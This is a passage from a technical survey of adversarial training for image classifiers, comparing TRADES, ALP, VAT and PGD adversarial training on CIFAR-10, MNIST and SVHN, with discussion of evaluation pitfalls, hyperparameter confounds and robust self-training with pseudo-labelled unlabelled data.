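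If an attack that doesn't use gradients finds more adversarial inputs than one that does, the gradients are probably misleading. *Square Attack* gives an example, the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained using PGD with an L∞ budget. The network kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 2 and 100 restarts, but Square Attack, which is gradient-free, reduced it to 16.7%. Gradient-free attacks can fail too. The MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing had 44.8% accuracy under SPSA with a single start, but only 4.1% under the strongest PGD attack.

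**An attack with an unlimited budget** should reduce robust accuracy to 0%, because it can change every pixel by any amount and so replace the image entirely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read ballots, found a network that still had 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 255/255, so the attack must have failed. Reaching 0% proves much less, since an attack may work with an enormous budget and still get stuck within a small one.

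AutoAttack combines several of these checks, and Square Attack is its gradient-free part. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the measured robustness of many models fell significantly under this stricter test. Recent methods can still have much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a new fast training method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

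## Measured robustness and accuracy of each method

None of the papers discussed here trains VAT, ALP and TRADES on the same network and tests all three with the same attack. Several papers compare TRADES with PGD adversarial training under matched conditions, and one includes ALP. Nearly all of these comparisons use CIFAR-10. VAT's published results are mostly for clean images.

### TRADES in 2019

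Zhang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10, the architecture Madry and colleagues had used, with TRADES at an L∞ budget of 0.031. They also implemented an older method that ALP later built on, which applies the label loss to both clean and adversarial inputs without a gap penalty.

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.29% | – | – |
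| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | – |
| Label loss on x and x' | 85.25% | 45.89% | – |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

With a weight of 6 on the gap penalty, TRADES was 9.6 points more robust than PGD adversarial training and 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. With a weight of 1, it was 2.1 points more robust and 1.3 points more accurate. The second result is better evidence for the gap penalty, because a method that only traded clean accuracy for robustness couldn't improve both. But that evidence depends on the PGD baseline being as good as it could have been.

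Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so the attack had nearly converged. AutoAttack still found more adversarial inputs. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists the network trained with a weight of 6 at 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3.5 points below its accuracy under 20-step PGD.

Weak attacks can reverse the ranking of the two TRADES networks. Under L-BFGS, an early attack based on general-purpose optimisation, the network with a weight of 1 had 84.41% accuracy and the one with a weight of 6 had 81.58%. The attack succeeded on so few images that these figures mostly reflect natural accuracy.

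The same problem affects a test in which the attacker computes perturbations on an ordinary network and applies them to a robust one. TRADES with a weight of 1 had 87.60% accuracy in this test, compared with 84.39% for a network that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD. The networks' natural accuracies were 88.64% and 85.49% respectively, so each lost about one point, and the test gives almost no evidence that either is more robust.

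On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, TRADES had no clear advantage over PGD adversarial training. It reached 99.48% natural accuracy and 96.07% under 40-step PGD, compared with 99.36% and 96.01% for PGD adversarial training, a difference in robust accuracy of six images out of 10,000.

TRADES also formed the basis of the winning entry in the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Attackers saw only predicted labels, and each network's score was the average L2 perturbation needed to fool it on Tiny ImageNet. The winner scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up. This is independent evidence that the method worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gap penalty, because competition entries differ in many ways besides the loss.

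### Early stopping and weight decay

In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks overfit. Robustness on test images often peaks soon after the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops, then declines even as the training loss keeps falling. They recommended early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the peak, found by measuring accuracy under PGD on held-out images. In benchmarks from that year, PGD adversarial training with early stopping matched almost all the improvements claimed for later methods, including TRADES.

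Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that early stopping couldn't fully explain this. The released TRADES code already stopped early, at epoch 76, one pass through the data after lowering the learning rate. Rice's version of PGD adversarial training was also much more robust than Madry's even without early stopping. They therefore compared the settings of 21 published methods and found large inconsistencies. Training ran for between 30 and 300 epochs, and the methods used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small.

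TRADES used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Rice's team used 5 × 10⁻⁴. In PGD adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 with a budget of 8/255, raising weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Natural accuracy barely changed, from 85.87% to 86.07%, so a researcher who tuned only for clean images would have missed the effect on robustness.

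Networks trained with smaller weight decay learned faster at first but began to lose robustness earlier. Even when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before this overfitting set in, the larger weight decay gave better robustness.

They then retrained TRADES with the same choices. Batch normalisation layers rescale the network's internal values. During the search for x', these layers can use statistics from the current batch ("train" mode in the table below) or running averages from earlier batches ("eval" mode). WideResNet-34-20 is twice as wide as WideResNet-34-10. The budget is 8/255 throughout, and each pair of figures gives PGD adversarial training first and TRADES second.

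| Network | Weight decay | Mode | Natural accuracy, PGD / TRADES | AutoAttack, PGD / TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 86.14% / 84.50% | 48.72% / 50.94% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 86.07% / 84.04% | 52.19% / 53.83% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Eval | 87.38% / 85.48% | 51.93% / 53.80% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 86.73% / 84.50% | 49.03% / 51.18% |
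| WideResNet-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Train | 86.97% / 85.87% | 53.26% / 54.22% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Eval | 87.62% / 86.43% | 53.14% / 54.39% |

TRADES is more robust in every row, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points, compared with 9.6 in the 2019 results. It also loses 1.1 to 2.2 points of natural accuracy, about as much as it gains in robustness. If an attacker perturbs a known share of the inputs, TRADES has the higher overall accuracy once that share exceeds 20% on the 2019 figures, but 55% on those in the second row of this table.

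The choice of weight decay can reverse the ranking of the methods. PGD adversarial training with the larger weight decay reaches 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than TRADES with the smaller one, and is also more accurate on clean images. A comparison that tunes only one of the methods could therefore rank either one higher, depending on which is tuned.

Small differences in these results also need caution. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES at budgets of both 0.031 and 8/255, which is about 0.0314. The larger budget should make the attack slightly stronger. With the larger weight decay on WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.64% to 53.80% in eval mode but rose from 53.51% to 53.83% in train mode. The budgets are too close to explain much of either change, so variation between training runs probably accounts for a good part of both. TRADES's lead is more convincing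 because it appears in all six rows.

Other training settings also affected robustness. With PGD adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of the lost accuracy. On ResNet-18, switching from the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%.

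Some settings look better under PGD than under a stronger attack. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* proposed ending the search for x' soon after the network misclassifies it. When Pang and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, natural accuracy rose by 4.0 points, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points under ten-step PGD and by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

Test attacks can also differ from their published descriptions. The same paper found that the TRADES evaluation code starts PGD from a random point, which the TRADES paper doesn't mention. It therefore reported separate results with a random start, so that its comparisons with TRADES used the same attack.

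### ALP beside PGD training and TRADES

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, trained WideResNet-34-10 with ALP, PGD adversarial training and TRADES. All three methods used ten attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 and ran for 100 epochs. The penalty weight was 6 for TRADES and 0.5 for ALP. Following a suggestion by Engstrom and colleagues, Pang, Yang and colleagues replaced ALP's targeted attacks with untargeted PGD, which removes a known weakness of the original method.

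Their ALP loss also uses the L2 distance instead of its square. The gradient of the distance has length 1 however large the gap is, so the weight of 0.5 doesn't have the same effect as in the experiments by Kannan and colleagues.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 0.031. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The feature attack works on the network's internal features.

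| Test | PGD adversarial training | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.75% | 87.18% | 84.62% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 52.29% | 56.48% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 50.13% | 54.84% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 50.54% | 53.58% |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 49.55% | 55.09% |
| SPSA, 80 iterations | 65.67% | 65.14% | 65.32% |

ALP has the highest natural accuracy of the three, by 0.4 points, and the lowest accuracy under 20-step PGD, 500-step PGD, FAB and the feature attack. It is 0.7 to 2.8 points less robust than PGD adversarial training in those four tests. TRADES is 2.4 to 3.2 points more robust than PGD adversarial training, but its natural accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

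This version of ALP shows no sign of the collapse that ended its apparent lead on ImageNet. Its lowest accuracy is 2.7 points below its accuracy under 20-step PGD, the same drop as for PGD adversarial training and close to the 2.9 points for TRADES. SPSA, which doesn't need access to the gradients, succeeds much less often than PGD against all three networks, which also suggests that the gradients are not badly misleading.

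Pang and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on ALP. ALP's accuracy under AutoAttack would probably have been at most about 50.5%, because AutoAttack includes FAB. They report one figure per test, with no measure of variation between training runs.

The earlier re-tests of ALP on CIFAR-10 fit this result. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, adding ALP to full adversarial training slightly lowered robust accuracy. In tests by Summers and Dinneen, ALP was slightly ahead under SPSA. ALP did not have a lead like that of TRADES in any of these three experiments.

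The same networks also classified CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. Average accuracy was 77.73% for ALP, 77.23% for PGD adversarial training and 75.36% for TRADES. Each average is 9.2 to 9.6 points below the method's natural accuracy, so the methods rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones. TRADES's extra resistance to adversarial perturbations gave it hardly any advantage on corrupted images.

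The paper mainly tested hypersphere embedding, which scales the features in the last hidden layer and the weights of the output layer to length 1. Each logit then becomes the cosine of an angle, and training adds a margin to widen the angles between classes. The method seemed to help ALP a lot. Natural accuracy rose to 89.91%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.29% to 57.69%.

Hypersphere embedding improved ALP's natural accuracy, but most of its apparent gain in robustness came from making the standard attack less effective. Accuracy fell to 51.78% under 500-step PGD and to 48.64% under the feature attack, which is lower than for ALP alone. Under SPSA with 80 iterations, it also fell from 65.14% to 63.89%.

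Pang and colleagues checked for a similar effect in PGD adversarial training with hypersphere embedding by attacking the training loss itself, including its scale and margin. This lowered accuracy under a 500-step attack from 57.59% to 52.54%. Accuracy without the embedding was 51.63%, so the gain from the embedding fell from about six points to 0.9.

### VAT's gain in natural accuracy

With all the training labels, VAT reduces test error from 1.11% to 0.64% on MNIST and from 6.67% to 5.81% on CIFAR-10. Out of 10,000 test images, that is 47 fewer mistakes on MNIST (a 42% reduction) and 86 fewer on CIFAR-10 (a 13% reduction).

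TRADES and PGD adversarial training reduce natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training of WideResNet-34-10 gave 95.29% natural accuracy, about ten points more than TRADES with a penalty weight of 6. On MNIST, natural accuracy was nearly the same for an ordinary network (99.50%) and TRADES (99.48%).

A network trained with VAT might have kept its natural accuracy because it is much less robust. The published results don't show whether this is the reason, because no experiment changes the differences between VAT and TRADES one at a time.

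Miyato and colleagues tested robustness with VAT's own perturbations, which can miss adversarial inputs that the repeated gradient steps of PGD would find. VAT's accuracy could therefore still collapse under PGD, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Kannan and colleagues published no accuracy figures for VAT as a defence, so its robustness under a modern test such as AutoAttack is unknown.

*TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) tests a close relative of VAT, tangent-normal adversarial regularisation (TNAR), as one of its baselines on corrupted images. Like VAT, TNAR penalises the KL divergence at perturbations found by power iteration, but it uses two perturbations per input. One stays close to the set of realistic images, as estimated by a separate generative model, and the other moves away from it.

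| Test set | No penalty | TNAR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.08% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 78.84% | 85.49% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.30% | 92.98% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 73.36% | 81.05% |

TNAR raised natural accuracy by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by more on corrupted images. It did not help on heartbeat recordings, where accuracy on clean inputs was 71.74% without a penalty and 70.98% with TNAR, a difference well within the variation between runs. Kozyra and Reinert did not run adversarial attacks on the TNAR networks, so these results support using VAT for its original purpose but do not show whether it works as a defence.

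### TRADES with generated training data

The largest later gains for TRADES came from more data and larger networks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used the TRADES loss to train on CIFAR-10 and tens of millions of images generated by a diffusion model. Their network reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, with natural accuracy of about 93%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues also used TRADES, with more data and a larger network, and reached about 74% under AutoAttack.

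Without generated data, the tuned TRADES networks of 2020 had reached about 54% robust accuracy. The improvement of 17 to 20 points is roughly ten times TRADES's lead over tuned PGD adversarial training. Natural accuracy also rose, by seven points or more, so the networks did not gain robustness by giving up natural accuracy. We can learn little from this comparison about which loss is best, because the data and the network changed but the loss did not.

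The papers discussed here contain no similar record for these losses on ImageNet. The TRADES paper reports no results on the full dataset, and ALP's early results there came from attacks with too few steps.

### TRADES as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use TRADES as a standard comparison. The next table gives results from three 2026 papers that trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and with PGD adversarial training. All three tested with AutoAttack, but Wei and colleagues used an L2 budget, so their robust accuracies are not comparable with the others.

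| Source and budget | Natural accuracy, PGD / TRADES | AutoAttack, PGD / TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| *SORA*, L∞ 8/255 | 79.37% / 78.45% | 46.15% / 46.50% |
| Wei and colleagues, L2 0.5 | 78.87% / 80.72% | 62.37% / 64.93% |
| Kozyra and Reinert, L∞ 8/255, no augmentation | 66.03% / 67.07% | 17.80% / 18.90% |

TRADES is again more robust than PGD adversarial training in every row, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. It also has higher natural accuracy in two of the three papers, unlike in the tuned comparisons from 2020. The baselines in those two papers may have been tuned less.

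The accuracies in the last row are low partly because Kozyra and Reinert trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. They wanted a controlled setting in which to test adding their own penalty, TASER, to other training losses.

TASER uses an estimate of how common different inputs are in the training data. Let s(x) be the gradient of the logarithm of their probability density, which points towards more typical images. Let f(x) be a smooth measure of how close the network is to a mistake:

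f(x) = log Σ exp(zₖ) − z_y, summed over the wrong classes k

The penalty is then

average of [ Δf(x) + s(x)·∇f(x) ]²

Here Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to the pixels, so the first term measures curvature. The second term measures how fast f changes in the direction of s. A pretrained diffusion model supplies s.

In one dimension, if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, s(x) is −x. For a straight line f(x) = ax, the bracket is −ax and the penalty is a², the squared slope. For f(x) = x², the bracket is 2 − 2x² and the penalty is 8, half from the curvature and half from the slope. So TASER discourages both steep and strongly curved outputs around the training data. It needs no search for x' because it doesn't compare the outputs on two inputs. Adding TASER to TRADES made training take 1.27 times as long.

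The effect on TRADES depended on the augmentation:

| Augmentation | Natural accuracy, TRADES alone / with TASER | AutoAttack, TRADES alone / with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% / 65.9% | 22.0% / 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% / 65.4% | 28.7% / 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 74.1% / 61.9% | 34.4% / 25.7% |

TASER raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation, but with the usual flips and crops it lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points and natural accuracy by 12.2. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the diffusion model's estimate of s may be wrong for augmented images, though they note that their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The best result with TASER, 30.0%, is below the 34.4% that TRADES reached with ordinary augmentation alone.

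The two TRADES networks that Kozyra and Reinert trained without augmentation also differ in accuracy under AutoAttack, with 18.9% in the comparison of methods and 22.0% in the augmentation experiment. This difference of 3.1 points is nearly three times TRADES's lead over PGD adversarial training in the same paper, so that lead is by itself weak evidence that TRADES is more robust.

Augmentation doesn't fully explain why these baselines are weak. With flips and crops, TRADES had only 34.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.50% in *SORA* for the same type of network, dataset and budget. Kozyra and Reinert used Adam and a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, both of which lowered robust accuracy in the *Bag of Tricks* experiments with PGD adversarial training. These choices may explain much of the 12-point difference. A new method's gain over such a baseline could disappear once the baseline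 has better settings.

### Results by method

The last table lists the main CIFAR-10 results. The networks are WideResNet-34-10 unless the first column names another. The VAT result comes from its own convolutional network, and the 2023 result from a larger WideResNet. All perturbation budgets are in the L∞ norm, and each year is when that network's results first appeared.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Budget | Year |
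|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT, own network | 94.19% | Unknown | – | – | 2017 |
| PGD adversarial training, as compared in the TRADES paper | 87.30% | 47.04% | PGD, 20 steps | 0.031 | 2019 |
| TRADES, original | 84.92% | 56.61% | PGD, 20 steps | 0.031 | 2019 |
| TRADES, original | 84.92% | 53.08% | AutoAttack | 0.031 | 2019 |
| ALP, untargeted | 87.18% | 50.13% | PGD, 500 steps | 0.031 | 2020 |
| PGD adversarial training, tuned | 86.07% | 52.19% | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 2020 |
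| TRADES, tuned | 84.04% | 53.83% | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 2020 |
| TRADES, generated data, larger network | About 93% | About 71% | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 2023 |
| PGD adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 79.37% | 46.15% | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 2026 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 78.45% | 46.50% | AutoAttack | 8/255 | 2026 |

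## Training with the gap penalty on unlabelled data

More training data and larger networks raised the robustness of TRADES networks far more than the choice between TRADES and PGD adversarial training did. Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, but some gap penalties can also be used to train on unlabelled images.

### Which penalties need a label

The KL penalty in VAT and TRADES compares p(x) with p(x'), and the search for x' maximises the same divergence. Neither step needs a label. TRADES uses the label only in the cross-entropy on x, so it can drop that term on unlabelled images and keep the penalty. PGD adversarial training can't use unlabelled images this way because its only loss is the cross-entropy on x', which needs a label.

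ALP's penalty, the squared distance between z(x) and z(x'), doesn't contain a label either. But ALP as published searches for x' by maximising the cross-entropy on the true label, so it can't use unlabelled images. The search can instead use the class that the network predicts for x. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, did this with a KL penalty and found that this search worked better than maximising KL directly. They suspect that the KL search does worse because its gradient is zero at x and it depends on the starting direction.

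They also explain why unlabelled images should help. Whether a prediction can change within the perturbation budget doesn't depend on the label, and such changes cause most robust errors. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues had 41 points of boundary error, which comes from these changes, and 13 points of natural error.

### How VAT spreads labels through a cluster

Suppose a single number describes each image. Cats form a bell-shaped cluster centred at 0 and dogs form one centred at 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only two images have labels, a cat at −2 and a dog at 5. A boundary halfway between these two images, at 1.5, classifies both correctly but puts 6.7% of all cats on the dog side.

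Moving this boundary barely lowers the cross-entropy, but it does lower the penalty. Most of the KL penalty comes from inputs close to the boundary, and unlabelled images are about 15 times as dense at 1.5 as at 3. Moving the boundary to 3 therefore cuts the penalty by a factor of about 15, if the network's output changes equally steeply in both places. Only 0.13% of each cluster is then on the wrong side, so the network classifies almost every image in the labelled cat's cluster as a cat.

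Miyato and colleagues demonstrated the penalty's effect on two-dimensional data with 8 labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, using a network with 50 hidden units. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was largest along the decision boundary. After 10 updates the boundary still ran through the data, but further training pushed it away from the points.

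Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, give a theoretical version of the argument. They assume that the best possible boundary runs through regions with few inputs (the cluster assumption). Among the classifiers whose predictions change least under small perturbations, they choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n labelled examples. The probability that this classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on more than a small share of inputs then falls exponentially with n.

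The theorem assumes an exact minimum over the true distribution of inputs and counts changes of class, whereas VAT penalises the KL divergence at one approximate perturbation per training input. The theorem therefore explains why VAT can work but doesn't guarantee that it will. If two classes share a cluster, the same mechanism spreads wrong labels.

Kim and colleagues also resolve the ambiguity between r and −r in VAT's search by computing the actual KL for both and keeping whichever gives the larger value. Their full method, FAT, also uses perturbed inputs near the boundary as examples of an extra "fake" class, which pulls the boundary towards regions with little data. On MNIST, FAT reached an accuracy similar to VAT's in a seventh of the training epochs.

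### VAT's results with few labels

The table gives test error with 1,000 labels on SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-10 (8% of its training labels). Augmentation here means shifting images and, on CIFAR-10, also flipping them.

| Network and training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, random perturbations | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Small, VAT | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Large, VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| Large, VAT and entropy term | 4.28% | 13.15% |
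| Large, VAT and augmentation | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| Large, VAT, entropy term and augmentation | 3.86% | 10.55% |

The entropy term penalises uncertain predictions on both labelled and unlabelled images. The KL penalty alone does not, because it is zero whenever the predictions at x and x' match, even if both are uncertain. With equal weights, the two terms add up to the cross-entropy penalty that the TRADES paper names.

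Compared with plain VAT on the small network, augmentation cut the CIFAR-10 error by 2.8 points, the entropy term by 0.8 and the larger network by 0.7, a total of 4.3 points. On SVHN, the entropy term mattered most, and the record results of 2017 depended on it. Without it, VAT with augmentation had an error of 5.42%, against 4.42% for temporal ensembling, a rival method that keeps predictions stable over the course of training.

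Later methods had much lower error. FixMatch (Sohn et al., 2020) reached about 4.3% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, though with a different network. It uses the network's confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily distorted copy. Like VAT, it rewards consistent predictions, but it uses strong image distortions instead of an adversarial search.

### Why robustness needs more data

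Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robustness can require far more training examples than accuracy. In their model, each input x has a label y of −1 or +1 and equals yμ plus Gaussian noise, where μ is a fixed vector. A simple classifier estimates μ by averaging y·x over the training examples. A rough estimate is enough for reasonable accuracy on clean inputs, but an L∞ attacker can exploit the error in every coordinate at once. The extra data needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

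These extra examples don't need true labels. One can train a first classifier on the labelled examples and use its predictions, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average of y·x contains (1 − 2e)μ instead of μ. With a third of them wrong, this term is a third as long as μ but points in the same direction, and the noise around it shrinks as more examples are added. The full proofs also account for the correlation between an input's noise and the error in its pseudo-label.

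Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in this model training with pseudo-labels achieves high robust accuracy with only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy requires. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of the model where a single labelled example is enough. The model strongly favours pseudo-labels because a straight boundary separates its two classes almost perfectly.

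The method needs more unlabelled data when some of it is irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues show that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the two classes, the method needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and therefore 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If half of the inputs are irrelevant, it needs four times as many in total.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training. They first train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones. They then train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss and a penalty weight of 6, using the pseudo-labels in the cross-entropy term for the unlabelled images. The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, and theirs was 96.0% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

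The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that is also the source of CIFAR-10. Most of its images show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh, "none of these", and kept the 50,000 images it was most confident about for each of the ten classes, 500,000 in total. They removed near-copies of test images. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else. Selecting the unlabelled images still required labelled data, because the classifier was trained on the CIFAR-10 labels.

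Each training batch contained equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. The attack in the next table has a budget of 8/255 and takes 40 steps from each of five starting points. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10 except the published TRADES network, which is WideResNet-34-10.

| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published network | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
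| TRADES, with early stopping | None | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, with KL penalty alone on extra images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training with pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust self-training gained 7.1 points of robust accuracy and 4.8 points of natural accuracy over the published TRADES network, whereas raising 1/λ increases robust accuracy but lowers natural accuracy. The robust gain also holds under AutoAttack, a stronger test, where RobustBench lists the network at 59.53%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network.

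The last row shows that extra data alone doesn't produce robustness. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images raised natural accuracy to 96.4% but left the network with no resistance to attack.

Adding more unlabelled images brought diminishing returns. With 100,000 instead of 500,000, robust self-training achieved roughly half the gain, although Carmon and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the method separately for each size. With only 8,000 true labels, the method produced a more robust model than training on all 50,000 labels without extra images.

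SVHN's 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones are all labelled, which made it possible to compare pseudo-labels with real ones. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the core images alone, 86.0% with pseudo-labels on the extra images and 86.4% with their true labels. Hiding the labels therefore lost only 0.4 of the 11.1 points gained from the extra images.

Carmon and colleagues also trained networks for a different defence, randomised smoothing, by replacing the adversarial search with Gaussian noise. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. A proof guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result of this vote, but the guarantee does not cover a single run of the network. Unlabelled images raised the guaranteed accuracy at an L∞ budget of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

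### Pseudo-labels or the label-free penalty?

The row with the KL penalty alone in the table above separates the effect of the penalty from that of the pseudo-labels. This method adapts VAT's idea by applying the penalty to the 500,000 extra images without labelling them. It gains 2.4 points of robust accuracy over early-stopped TRADES on the same type of network. Robust self-training keeps the penalty and adds cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels, which gains another 6.0 points. Pseudo-labels therefore account for about 70% of the total gain in robust accuracy in this experiment, and for all of the gain in natural accuracy.

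One likely reason is that the pseudo-labels are more accurate targets. On an unlabelled image, the penalty pulls p(x') towards the network's own prediction on x, and a robust network misclassifies about one clean image in six, compared with one in 25 for the network that produced the pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues also suggest that it helps to fix the targets before robust training begins.

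Entropy minimisation helped VAT on clean images but lowered robust accuracy here. On a smaller network, applying the label-free penalty to extra images raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 53.6%. Adding the entropy term reduced it to 52.9% at a weight of 0.1 and to 43.4% at 0.6. At a weight of 3, even natural accuracy was only 19.1%.

Strong augmentation didn't improve robustness either. Carmon and colleagues applied Cutout and AutoAugment, which clearly improve ordinary training, to the labelled images and got robust accuracies of 51.2% and 47.4%, both below the TRADES network's 55.4%. Methods that improve accuracy on clean images when labels are few may therefore do little for robustness.

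Uesato and colleagues compared the same two uses of unlabelled data with different losses. On labelled images, they trained with cross-entropy on x'. On unlabelled images, they used one of these:

online targets: 5 · KL(p(x)‖p(x')), with p(x) held fixed

fixed targets: CE(x'), with a pseudo-label in place of y

A third version, UAT++, uses both terms. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 4,000 labelled images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, training on the labelled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy. Online targets added 12.9 points, fixed targets did significantly better, and UAT++ did best, at 54.1%. Training with the true labels of all 36,000 images would have given 55.5%, so UAT++ achieved 94% of the gain possible from the extra labels. The paper's figure of 97.6% is closer to the ratio of the two accuracies than to the share of the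 gain.

Their comparison included a version of VAT adapted to the L∞ norm, which takes a single signed step of size ε instead of using power iteration. It was 6.4 points less robust than online targets, which use almost the same penalty but take ten steps to find x'. VAT's brief search was good enough for accuracy on clean images, but it seems to hurt robustness.

Both groups found that pseudo-labels help more on CIFAR-10 than the KL penalty alone, but their results differ on whether the penalty needs a fixed target. When Uesato and colleagues let the gradient pass through both outputs on unlabelled images and used no pseudo-labels, the network learned to give every class equal probability on those images, and test accuracy stayed close to chance. In Carmon's experiments, fixing the clean output made no difference to final performance. Uesato's group gave the penalty more weight relative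 to the labelled images in some settings, which may explain the difference, but they describe their observation as informal and possibly specific to their set-up.

### How much wrong labels and irrelevant images matter

Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pseudo-labels by training the first classifier on fewer images. Robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even when 48% were wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points above that of the best method without unlabelled data. In ordinary training, by contrast, natural accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each point increase in label error.

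Their explanation is that unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction stable. Training x' towards a wrong but fixed class still discourages the prediction from changing around x. This fits the small effect of moderate label errors, but it can't fully explain the success of pseudo-labels, because the KL penalty also encourages stability and achieved less.

They then trained on all of CIFAR-10 and on their own selection from Tiny Images. The MultiTargeted attack in the table runs a separate search towards each class, with 200 steps and 20 starting points per class. The number after each network's name is its depth in layers.

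| Training | Natural accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ with 100,000 images, 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ with 200,000 images, 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ with 500,000 images, 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ with 200,000 images, 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At equal depth, the best version beat TRADES by 5.1 points under the short attack but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted. The widely quoted gain of about four points comes from the 106-layer network, and the comparison has no TRADES network of that depth, so the gain combines the effects of data and network size. Carmon's comparison isolates the effect of the data better.

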